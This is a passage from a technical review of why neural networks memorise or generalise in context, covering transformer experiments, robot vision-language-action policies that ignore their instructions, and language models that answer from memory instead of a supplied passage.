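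The estimated complexity stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, even though the networks had more lists to store. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks had memorised their tasks incompletely.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* helps explain why the generalising solution eventually becomes simpler than the memorising one. Its mathematical analysis treats the generalising solution as a cut-down version of the memorising solution that keeps only the Gaussian statistics of the training tasks, which are their average and how their entries vary together. For lists of eight numbers, that means 8 averages and 36 variances and covariances, or 44 numbers however many tasks there are. Storing the tasks themselves takes eight numbers each, which comes to fewer than 44 only up to five tasks. The networks of Carroll and colleagues first showed partial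 detours at six tasks. The match may be a coincidence, since the count leaves out whatever the network needs to make use of the numbers.

It also suggests why a network that has not yet memorised its tasks would learn a useful general rule. Ridge regression depends on the task distribution only through its average and spread, and those of a large random sample of tasks are close to those of the whole distribution.

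Consistent with this, when Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay, their transformers needed fewer tasks to generalise but performed worse overall.

### Other accounts of the trade-off

The formula that Carroll and colleagues use comes from a theory of Bayesian inference. With n training samples, a loss gap Δℓ and a complexity gap Δλ, the log-odds in favour of memorising are approximately

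n Δℓ − Δλ ln n.

If the loss gap is 0.01 and the complexity gap is 10, memorising becomes the better choice after about 9,100 samples. Doubling the complexity gap slightly more than doubles this number, to about 19,800, whereas it quadrupled the time in the worked example for Wurgaft and colleagues. The two formulas predict the same order of solutions but different durations for the general one. Carroll and colleagues use their formula only as a qualitative guide, because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference.

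Wurgaft and colleagues also cite *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) as reaching a similar conclusion. That paper argues that the usual training loss, summed over a sequence, is a description length like the one Shinoda and colleagues estimated, except that the model improves by reading its context and not through repeated retraining. The total is small only if the model predicts well after a few examples, and simple rules need fewer examples than complex ones. Training therefore encourages the model to infer simple rules from its context.

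Elmoznino and colleagues tested this by training one transformer to predict the label of a new input and another to predict the label of an input already in its context. The first transformer inferred simpler functions and predicted better from short contexts, but the two did equally well with long contexts.

However, the complexity in this argument is that of the rule the model infers from context, not that of the trained weights. A full description of the data would also have to include the learner, which the training loss leaves out. A network can therefore shorten its descriptions by storing every training task in its weights. If the weights store 512 urns, for example, identifying one takes only 9 bits. Elmoznino and colleagues rely on a varied set of tasks to prevent such memorisation, and suggest looking for ways to make the learner simpler too. Their result helps explain why in-context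 learning produces simple rules, but not why a network would learn from context when it could memorise.

#### Simple rules need less data

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, explain the order of the two solutions in the urn task without fitting any parameters or estimating complexity from files. They ask how much data an ideal learner would need to discover what the training urns contain. For a large enough training set, its extra loss from not knowing them exactly is about

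(number of urns × (number of colours − 1)) / (2 × number of balls in the training data).

With 512 urns and 32 colours, reducing this loss to 0.01 nats per ball takes about 794,000 balls, or 6,200 sequences of 128. Doubling the number of urns would double the data needed. The generalising rule only has to turn colour counts into probabilities, which takes about 32², or 1,024, parameters however many urns there are. The network can therefore learn this rule first if there are enough urns.

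Transformers followed these predictions closely. When trained on 32 urns, they predicted balls from those urns as well as the memorising predictor but did worse than uniform guessing on new urns. When trained on 8,192 urns, they matched the generalising predictor on both training urns and new ones.

The loss term in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula uses a memorising predictor that has every training task built in from the start, whereas a real network has to learn the tasks first. The complexity penalty may therefore partly reflect the data and time this learning takes. If so, the network can learn the general solution first because it is quicker to estimate, without any separate preference for simplicity. The delay should then grow in proportion to the number of urns. Wurgaft and colleagues found faster growth, but they counted training steps, whereas Cagnetta and Christensen varied the size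 of a fixed training set, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

### Wider networks and the penalty for complexity

When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feedforward layers of their networks, the networks memorised more tasks. In the fitted formula, β fell exponentially with width, so the penalty for complexity became weaker.

A small change in β can greatly affect when memorising takes over. Suppose the memorising predictor takes 100,000 bits and the generalising predictor 1,000. Reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 makes the complexity term 3.4 times smaller, so with α = 0.5, memorising would take over about 11 times sooner.

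This supports the concern that overparameterised models are more likely to memorise, but does not show why. A lower fitted β could also reflect greater capacity or faster memorising.

The effect of width varies across experiments. Wider transformers kept their in-context learning for longer on handwritten characters, but widening the larger regression transformer did not change its threshold. Kirsch and colleagues found that their models could generalise only if they were large enough.

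Kirsch and colleagues offer a possible reason for the last result. Across architectures, the ability to learn new tasks depended less on the number of weights than on the size of the *state*, the information a network can carry forward from the examples it has seen. An LSTM, a recurrent network that has to fit everything it has seen into a fixed-size state, reached only 25.4% on new digit tasks. A larger transformer can therefore have both more room for stored answers and more working memory for learning from context. Which effect dominates probably depends on which of the two the smaller model was short of.

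### Whether memorising always wins in the end

Both log-odds formulas imply that, for any finite number of tasks, a model will eventually memorise if doing so gives even a slightly lower loss. But Raventós and colleagues found that above a threshold number of tasks, further training brought their transformers closer to ridge regression instead.

Wurgaft and colleagues say their own runs refute the claim that such networks only move towards the general solution. Raventós and colleagues had based that claim on the distance to ridge regression alone. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance to both predictors in regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, and found that the network approached both, but approached the memorising one faster. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but 512 tasks is far below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues reported, so the runs do not show what happens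 above them.

The formula also seems to overstate how completely networks memorise. With a constant learning rate, many networks stopped moving towards the memorising predictor before they reached it. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped, but in one regression experiment this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. For urns, Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512 to see memorising take over. The switch to memorising did not follow the predicted curve in either case.

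Carroll and colleagues do not settle why their networks stayed with ridge regression. They suggest that the networks may have lacked capacity, trained too briefly or lost some of their ability to change, or that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference. The second threshold that Gibson and colleagues inferred for Markov chains would fit a lack of capacity. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the wait becomes infinite only if the loss advantage disappears.

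Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data can act as regularisation, because it stops a learner before a more complex rule becomes worthwhile. For the same reason, stopping early can preserve a general solution that a model learns before it starts to memorise. Stopping early would not help a model with only a few training tasks, because memorising is then both simpler and more accurate. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar difference in a simplified model. With few tasks, the test loss rose during training even as the training loss fell, whereas with many tasks both fell throughout.

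## Robot policies that ignore their instructions

Robots often learn from very few tasks, which makes memorising simpler and more accurate. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, has four suites of ten tasks each, with 50 demonstrations per task.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, add a module that generates movements (the *action expert*), and train the two to imitate human demonstrations.

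The instruction corresponds to the support set, and the image to the query. If every training scene with a closed drawer comes with the instruction "open the drawer", a policy can learn the direct solution of opening any closed drawer it sees, without using the instruction. The policy then fails when someone asks for the cup next to the drawer.

### How much an instruction can add

Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. The information that the instruction adds about the action, for a policy that already has the image, is

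I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

An instruction therefore can't add more than the uncertainty that the image leaves about it:

- If each scene has one instruction, the limit is 0 bits.
- If each scene has four equally likely instructions, the limit is 2 bits. The instruction adds the full 2 bits only if all four call for different movements. If they are two pairs of paraphrases, it adds 1 bit.
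- If one instruction accompanies a scene 97% of the time and three others 1% each, the limit is 0.24 bits.

The same quantity equals H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ), the lowest log loss a policy can reach without the instruction minus the lowest it can reach with it. So the loss of the best image-only policy exceeds that of the best policy using both inputs by at most H(ℓ | v).

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, derive this bound and estimate H(ℓ | v) by training a classifier to guess the instruction from one randomly chosen video frame. The estimate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for LIBERO and 0.072 (about 0.1 bits if they used natural logarithms) for their own pick-and-place data.

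The second figure is surprisingly low. Each pick-and-place scene has four objects and a randomly chosen target, so the first frame should leave about 2 bits of uncertainty. But once the gripper has closed on an object, the image shows which one is the target. If one frame in twenty leaves 2 bits and the rest leave none, the average is 0.1 bits. The average can therefore be small even if the robot needs the instruction to choose correctly at a few moments. The classifier may also have lowered the figure by memorising some scenes.

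### The added assumption about simplicity

The bound shows that the instruction can reduce the training loss only slightly, but this does not mean that training must end at the image-only policy. If H(ℓ | v) is zero, the two policies have the same training loss, and if it is slightly above zero, the policy that uses the instruction may have a slightly lower loss.

Xu and colleagues get from the bound to a prediction by adding that the image-only policy is simpler because it ignores an input, and they conclude that training produces it. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same group, makes the assumption about training explicit by stating that gradient descent from a randomly initialised action expert "is biased toward this vision-only solution". This assumption is step 4 of the five-step argument. Neither paper measures the complexity of the two policies.

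In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) go further and say that zero conditional information prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already captures. This does not follow, because a policy that chose its movements from the instruction would also have zero conditional information on such data, as the copying rule does in the four-character game with fixed labels. Only new combinations of scene and instruction can show which input a policy uses.

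### Removing the instruction

Researchers have removed the instruction in two ways. Lian and colleagues trained and tested a model without instructions to see how well it could perform from the image alone. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) left the instruction out only at test time, using three models trained with instructions (OpenVLA-OFT, π₀ and π₀.₅).

| Success on LIBERO | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
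|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with instructions | 97.8% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 92.0% |
| Trained and tested without instructions | 90.2% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 86.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed at test | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π₀.₅, instruction removed at test | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π₀, instruction removed at test | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |

The ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so the image leaves log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about the task, and a policy that guesses will be right about one time in ten. In the other suites, the scene usually identifies the task.

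With their instructions, the three models of Fang and colleagues all succeeded in at least 85% of trials on every suite. OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed them outside Goal, but π₀ did badly everywhere without them. The demonstrations made an image-only policy possible for all three models, but they didn't all come to rely on it equally. (An empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input, which may account for part of π₀'s drop.)

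The tie is looser in more varied data. On two large sets of real robot recordings, Lian and colleagues measured a training loss of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The loss without instructions is about 60% higher, though they call the two comparable. In a simulator that looked unlike the recordings, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the ordinary model succeeded in 55.2% of trials. This shows that a model needs the instruction in that simulator, but it doesn't show that the ordinary model had ignored it.

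### Contradicting the instruction, and removing the usual target

A stricter test gives the robot a different instruction in a familiar scene. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of 50 such tasks, LIBERO-CF, and recorded which object the gripper touched as well as whether the robot completed the task.

OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of trials and completed the new task in 0.4%. It completed the scene's original task instead in 78.6% of trials. π₀.₅ completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the original one in 60.9%.

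To test whether the robots failed new tasks because they lacked the skills, Fang and colleagues also removed the object that the original task used. With the same new instructions, average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%, and the models touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%. The models therefore had some of the skills they needed, but had been moving the arm towards the familiar object instead. Removing an object also makes it easier to touch the right one by chance, so not all of the gain reflects better use of the instruction.

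In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained each model on the same two LIBERO tasks, filmed from different camera angles, then swapped the angles at test time. π₀ attempted the task it had seen from the current camera angle, not the one requested, in 99% of trials. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never did, and a variant of SmolVLA with an older vision-language model did so in 45%. Because the training data were the same, the pretrained model helps determine whether a policy adopts this shortcut. SmolVLA was still not good at following instructions, and completed the requested task in only 10% of the swapped trials.

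Driving models raise the same concern. *Language2Drive* (2026) reports that opposite instructions sometimes changed the planned path only slightly. It adds that experiments without instructions are still needed to find out how much of this happens because the models rely on the scene.

### Training remedies

#### A factorised policy

Xu and colleagues split the policy into two parts:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ πᵖ(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a).

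The first part uses only the image to propose movements that make sense in the scene, and the second scores how well each movement fits the instruction. The image-only part is trained first and then frozen, so any further reduction in loss has to come mainly from the second part. This works only if the image-only part leaves some error to reduce, so it needs training scenes with more than one possible instruction.

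In the pick-and-place simulation, the BayesVLA system succeeded in 84% of trials with familiar objects and 56% with new ones, compared with 48% and 38% for π₀.₅. But BayesVLA uses a separate pretrained model to propose grasps. Without a separate grasping stage, it did slightly worse than π₀.₅, so the grasping model probably accounts for much of the lead. On LIBERO, where the image almost completely determines the instruction, BayesVLA succeeded in only 10% of trials when the instruction named a different object. The method also needs two rounds of training, usually on separate halves of the data.

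#### A likelihood-ratio objective

LangForce adds a reward for actions that reveal which instruction the robot received:

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

If four instructions are equally likely and the robot's action fits only one of them, the log ratio is 2 bits. If the image already determines the instruction, the log ratio is zero whatever the robot does. In principle, then, this objective also needs ambiguous scenes.

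To estimate the terms, Lian and colleagues add 64 extra tokens that carry information to the action expert. The tokens can use only the image when placed before the instruction, but both the image and the instruction when placed after it. However, the training objective scores the tokens placed before the instruction. These can't contain anything about the instruction that the image lacks, so the objective mostly rewards predicting the instruction from the image. Some of the benefit may come from preserving the model's language ability. LangForce could still solve a written mathematics problem after robot training, whereas the ordinary model produced gibberish.

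Average success in the unfamiliar simulator rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, with the extra tokens alone contributing 2.3 points of the gain. A real robot picking up vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, up from 71. Training needs a second pass through part of the network, which the researchers describe as a marginal overhead, but running the robot takes no extra computation.

#### Pretraining the action expert

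Xu and colleagues argue in *APT* that a randomly initialised action expert quickly learns to rely on the image and then sends harmful gradients into the vision-language model. They therefore first train the action expert on images and actions alone, with the vision-language model frozen. They then add layers that process the instruction, and train the whole policy.

The clearest evidence comes from their own model with and without the first stage, with the vision-language model trainable in the final stage:

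| Success in the pick-and-place simulation | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Two stages | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

This is some evidence against the idea that a model keeps the direct solution once it has learned it, because the first stage deliberately teaches an image-only policy. But the pick-and-place scenes contain several possible targets, so the image-only policy still makes errors that only the instruction can correct. The small transformers that never learned to copy after completing another strategy had almost no error of this kind left.

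Fang and colleagues found the opposite effect when they fine-tuned π₀.₅ on LIBERO and randomly left out instructions. Given new instructions in the familiar Spatial scenes, the model touched the requested object in 9.5% of trials, down from 39.3%. Here the image usually determined the task, so training without instructions may have strengthened the direct solution.

The main drawback of APT is the amount of data and training it needs. Its full version uses four large datasets, one with over a million recordings, and trains for 100,000 steps in each stage. Two-stage training on the pick-and-place data alone also helped, but much less with new objects.

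#### Scrubbing visual cues

Gerigk and colleagues make the image a less reliable cue to the task during training. They train a classifier to identify the task from the visual features, and reverse its gradient so that the visual part of the network learns to make this harder. The visual cues therefore keep changing, while the instruction remains a stable cue. After training, the visual features still contain information about the task, since a new classifier can recover the task from them.

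In the swapped-camera test, π₀ completed the requested task in 48% of trials with the method, up from 0%, and it no longer followed the camera angle at all. For π₀.₅, the method failed in one of three runs, and average success with the original camera angles fell from 66% to 45%. The method needs task labels and a penalty strength tuned for each model. Gerigk and colleagues chose that strength partly by its success on the swapped combinations, which a developer may not have. They tested only pairs of tasks.

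### Guidance at run time

A trained policy can also be corrected while it runs. Fang and colleagues compute one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without).

Suppose the image-only action moves the arm 10 cm to the left, and adding the instruction reduces this to 4 cm. With ω = 1.5, the arm moves 1 cm to the left, and with ω = 3 it moves 8 cm to the right. If adding the instruction doesn't change the action, ω has no effect.

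On LIBERO-CF, guidance raised π₀.₅'s success rate from 13.2% to 16.8% without additional training, and to 21.7% with a separately trained image-only model. Guidance increased the time to compute each sequence of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the image-only model nearly doubled the memory needed.

A few contradictory demonstrations helped more. On four real-robot tasks, π₀.₅ succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternative instructions, 8 with one demonstration per task and 22 with two. Guidance raised these successes to 8, 20 and 30. Like reshuffled labels, the demonstrations work by pairing similar scenes with conflicting answers.

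### When the instruction is the shortcut

These remedies are all meant to give the instruction more influence, but an instruction can also trigger a memorised movement. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed scenes and instructions in 381 trials with π₀.₅. In 69% of them, the robot followed a movement familiar from training, from either the original task or another one.

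The arm used vision to guide its movement, but not to choose which object to pick up. In nine trials, Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and also moved the one now in the target's usual place by 10 cm. The arm tracked the wrong object to its new position every time, so it was not replaying fixed coordinates.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the two kinds of shortcut in six models. They first swapped the requested object with another. Five models almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old location, and π₀.₅ usually did. This did not reveal the cause, because both the scene and the instruction pointed to that location. They then left the scene alone and asked for a different object:

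- OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location from the scene's original task, so the image had triggered the memory.
- π₀, π₀-FAST and usually π₀.₅ went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes, so the instruction had triggered it.

π₀.₅ could nevertheless locate the moved object. Its attention from the object's name to the image followed the object to its new position. Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction reaches the action expert. One runs through the image, where the name helps to find the object, and the other runs straight from the words to the action. In 200 trials with a moved target, the unaltered model reached the target 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the model still reached the target in 199 of 200 trials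 without the direct route, so ordinary tests would not reveal the conflict.

Zhang and colleagues use this for a more selective form of guidance, which strengthens the route through the image and removes the effect of the direct route. Success with moved objects in the Object suite rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, though each step required three evaluations of the action expert instead of one. Success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. Fang and colleagues' guidance amplifies both routes, and it lowered success on the original tasks to 87.7%. It also cut correct reaches for a moved tin of soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, because it strengthened the memory of where the soup used to be as well.

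The effects of the other remedies are harder to compare, because two groups obtained very different results on the same benchmark, LIBERO-PRO:

| Average success on Spatial, Object and Goal | Objects swapped | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, tested by Xu and colleagues | 25% | 1% |
| LangForce, tested by Xu and colleagues | 8% | 23% |
| APT, tested by Xu and colleagues | 32% | 33% |
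| π₀.₅, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 32% | 30% |
| APT, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 19% | 31% |
| π₀.₅ with selective guidance, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 45% | 34% |

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, LangForce followed new requests better than π₀.₅ but did worse when objects were moved. They suggest that LangForce relies too heavily on language, which would be the opposite shortcut. But π₀.₅ scored 1% on new requests in one set of tests and 30% in the other, so its low score may be due in large part to the test set-up. Chen and colleagues corrected how LIBERO-PRO delivers its instructions, and a fault there might explain the lower figure.

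### Which input is the direct route

Chen and colleagues point out that in much of LIBERO, the scene and the instruction each identify the training task almost perfectly. So a policy can use either one to recall a stored movement. The roles are reversed in models that follow the instruction, where the instruction is the query and the scene is the context that the policy fails to use.

A similar bound covers this case. If g is the place the arm should go, then

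I(g; v | ℓ) ≤ H(g | ℓ).

If the bowl is always in the same place when the instruction mentions it, the image adds 0 bits about where to reach. If the bowl is equally likely to be in any of four places, the image can add as much as 2 bits.

This weakens the argument from simplicity. If ignoring an input makes a policy simpler, ignoring the scene when choosing a target should simplify it as much as ignoring the instruction. The argument doesn't predict which input a model will neglect, and models trained on the same LIBERO tasks differed in which one they neglected. π₀.₅ can use both shortcuts, since it often completes the scene's usual task when the instruction is missing. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests that training may teach models to use language mainly as a "task identifier". In its tests, models had trouble following instructions about how to perform a task, even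 when their designers had tried to strengthen instruction following.

Chen and colleagues address this problem by pairing the same instruction with scenes that require different movements. They mirror or shift the training scenes, replay the altered movements in simulation and keep the successful ones. They also train on each scene and its altered version in the same update. This method raised the success rate with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, successes with objects in new positions rose from 3 to 35 of 40 trials, with the same number of demonstrations.

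Their first attempt at this reduced success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%. It mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the model could not easily infer which movement to make. Left-right mirroring and added shifts made the difference visible and restored performance. Conflicting answers help only if the model can infer from its inputs which answer applies, just as a random label key helps only if the model can infer it from the support set.

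## Language models that answer from memory when a document is supplied

Just as a robot policy can complete a familiar task without using its instruction, a language model can often answer a question without using the supplied document. If a user supplies a biography of the footballer Lionel Messi and asks which country he plays for, the model can read the answer in the passage or recall it from *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. Recall is the direct solution. The question is the query, and the passage serves as the support set.

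Developers follow pretraining with *instruction tuning*, a shorter stage of training on example requests and good responses. Some of the requests include a passage, and how much they teach the model to use it depends on how much the passage helps the model predict the response. If the model gives "Argentina" a probability of 95% without the biography and 99% with it, the passage reduces the loss by only log₂(0.99/0.95), or 0.06 bits. If the request is to rank five players by a table of scores, a model without the table has to guess among 120 orders, and the table can reduce the loss by up to 6.9 bits.

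### Changing the answer in the passage

Reading and recall give the same answer when the passage agrees with memory, so researchers test models on passages that contradict it. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name of the same type. One altered passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917. They then measured the *memorisation ratio*,

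M = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is how often the model gives the original answer and p_s how often it gives the substitute. A model that gives the original 20% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time has a ratio of 0.29.

T5, a language model that writes out its answers, kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases when fine-tuned on Natural Questions and in up to 75% when fine-tuned on NewsQA. This share rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, which fits the concern about overparameterised models. It also depended on the quality of the training passages, which makes sense because when a passage lacks the answer, the model can fit the example only from memory.

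### Use of the passage rises and then falls

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked the same kind of conflict during instruction tuning. They fine-tuned three models, Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, on three common datasets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. Because automatic name-swapping often misses a mention and leaves a passage that contradicts itself, they built more careful tests:

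- 500 biographies of real people with some of the facts changed;
- 400 questions about invented world events, such as an earthquake that moves Afghanistan's capital to Herat;
- requests to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

Llama2-7B initially followed the supplied information about 30% of the time. This rose to 60% early in tuning and fell to about 35% by the end. On the invented events, the rate rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. This rise and fall appeared across the models and datasets, and it resembles the transience of in-context learning in small transformers. Scores on standard benchmarks kept rising after the decline began. These benchmarks included SQuAD, a reading test whose passages contain true answers, so an ordinary reading test would not have revealed the problem.

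Goyal and colleagues then used Llama2-7B and Alpaca to look for the examples responsible for the decline. Performance on questions about capitals still declined after they removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals, so the model was not just memorising the tested facts. It also declined when they kept only the 30% of examples that came with a passage or other input. Fine-tuning on SQuAD, where every answer appears word for word in the passage, produced the same rise and fall.

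Removing the examples where the passage was least necessary did work. The researchers measured how well the model could predict each response without the passage and discarded the most predictable 25%. Use of the passage then barely declined on Alpaca or SQuAD. This is good evidence that redundant passages cause the decline, and that including passages in the training data is not enough to prevent it. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, reports that training with passages makes models depend more on the passage and less on memory. Both findings can hold if enough of the passages contain something the model does not already know.

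### How the gradient can change direction

In Goyal and colleagues' explanation, examples that need the passage have a high loss at first, so they dominate the gradient and direct the model's attention to the passage. Once the model answers these well, the gradient comes mainly from examples it can also answer from memory, and these direct its attention back to the subject of the question.

A one-number model shows the two forces. Let p be the share of attention on the passage, with the rest on the subject. Suppose the passage adds 4p to the logit of the right answer, and memory adds another 12(1 − p) when the model knows the fact. With one example of each kind, the gradients are:

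| Attention on the passage | Pull towards the passage, from the example that needs it | Pull towards memory, from the known fact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.24 | 0.0002 |
| 94% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

If the passage contradicts a known fact, the model gives the passage's answer only when 4p exceeds 12(1 − p), which requires p to be above 75%. A modest shift of attention can therefore reverse the model's answer in such a conflict while every training answer stays correct.

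With small gradient steps, however, p in this model would rise to 94% and stay there. Goyal and colleagues prove a reversal in a one-layer transformer, but the proof covers only two consecutive steps at a suitably chosen learning rate, so it does not explain a decline that lasts for hundreds of steps. They also prove that when the weights that store facts can change, the model begins to memorise the answers to examples that once needed the passage, which would gradually reduce how strongly training favours using the passage. But use of the passage often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, when the model had not yet seen any example twice, so memorising those answers can't be the whole explanation. The filtering experiment gives stronger support to their account of which examples cause the decline than the proof gives to their account of how those examples cause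 it.

As with the fixed-label tasks, if the passage and the model's memory never conflict in training, the loss does not determine which one the model should use when they do.

### Counterfactual examples

Filtering has drawbacks, because models trained on the filtered data did worse on standard benchmarks and many instruction datasets do not separate the passage from the request. An alternative is to add examples in which the passage contradicts what the model has memorised, which serves the same purpose as giving conflicting labels to one input. Longpre and colleagues found that training on their altered passages almost eliminated answers from memory and improved results on questions from a different source by 4% to 7%.

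Goyal and colleagues had less success. They added altered passages to Alpaca, equal to 10% of its size. This improved results on the biographies, which resemble the added passages, but not on the famous sayings. Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. A model that had learned to read the passage should do well whether the passage is true or altered, so this model may have partly learned to avoid familiar answers. Adding altered passages to TULU made little difference, but there they were only 1% of the data.

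They also tried updating only the weights that control where attention goes, so that the model would store fewer new facts. The model then used the passage more in some tests but scored lower on benchmarks.

### Short falsehoods and longer passages

Across newer studies, instruction tuning can make models less likely to follow a false statement, but the effect depends heavily on how the statement is presented. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three pretrained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. They presented the same false claims either in one sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or in a longer passage with supporting detail.

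| How often the model followed the falsehood | One sentence, before tuning | One sentence, after tuning | Longer passage, before tuning | Longer passage, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 68% | 26% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 65% | 22% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 | 87% | 37% | 100% | 99% |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to accept an unsupported contradiction, but that a coherent passage can still change their answers. However, the passages they compare differ in more than coherence. The longer ones repeat the false answer three to five times and end with a question. The short version is one false sentence followed by the start of the same sentence, so a pretrained model could complete it just by continuing the pattern.

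Repetition alone can have a large effect. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) lengthened contradictory passages by either explaining the contradiction or repeating the text. When the task was to use only the passage, repetition helped models about as much as explanation, or more.

Larger models often accept a single false sentence supplied with a question. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five instruction-tuned models 450 questions, each with one false sentence. In a second test, each model first answered the question and then saw the sentence presented as a new, conflicting source. A third test used 100 of the questions, with an instruction for the model to rely on its own knowledge.

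| How often the model followed the false sentence | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

Many of these questions were obscure, and without a document the models answered only 40% to 62% of them correctly, so they often had no correct memory to override. But Claude and GPT-5.5 also followed the sentence 99% of the time on the best-known third of the questions. Instruction tuning therefore does not generally produce the scepticism that Pandere and colleagues found in small models. They also used prompts without the usual chat format, which may matter as much as model size.

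### Both strategies exist before fine-tuning

The small transformers in the experiments had to learn both copying and memorising from scratch, and they could finish learning one before they started learning the other. A pretrained language model can already do both, so fine-tuning changes how much it relies on each. That is a much smaller change and probably easier to reverse.

Pandere and colleagues found that, before and after tuning, largely the same attention heads determined whether their models answered from the passage or from memory. When the falsehood was a single sentence, eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same. Suppressing the five heads that contributed most to following the passage made the pretrained models follow it 31 to 83 percentage points less often. Suppressing random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

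Prompts can also make models rely more on the document without any training. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use *only* the document, all five followed it essentially every time. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) builds such a cue into training by adding a special marker to the examples that depend on the supplied text. Models learn to pay more attention to that text when the marker is present.

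The fourth step of the five-step argument therefore has to change here, from whether training finds the context-using strategy to whether training teaches the model when to use it.

### A learned shortcut or reasonable doubt

In all these tests the passage is false, so a model that answers from memory may be right to do so. Suppose memory is right with probability m, the source is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. If exactly one of them is right, the odds in favour of memory are

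m(1 − r) / ((1 − m)r).

The model should follow whichever is more reliable, its memory or the source. With m = 0.9 and r = 0.6, the odds are 6 to 1 in favour of the model's own answer, so it should keep it. If r rises to 0.95, the odds fall to about 1 to 2, and it should follow the source.

Some behaviour is consistent with reasonable doubt about the document. In the second of Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude followed the false sentence for 95% of the most obscure facts but only 72% of the best-known ones. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested 18 models on about 66,000 false statements and found that appeals to authority were unusually persuasive, while hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief were not. But talking to the model as if to a child was also unusually persuasive, even though that tone is unrelated to whether a source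 is reliable. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that resistance to contrary evidence was weaker for rules with more exposure in training, whereas reasonable doubt would predict stronger resistance.

The results of Goyal and colleagues are harder to explain as the model doubting its source. Compliance with a request to end a saying with "heavy" still rose to 70% and then fell, although the request makes no factual claim that the model could doubt. Telling the model to answer only from the passage did not prevent the decline on the factual tests. The redundant training examples also contain passages that agree with what the model has already learned, which should, if anything, make it trust passages more.

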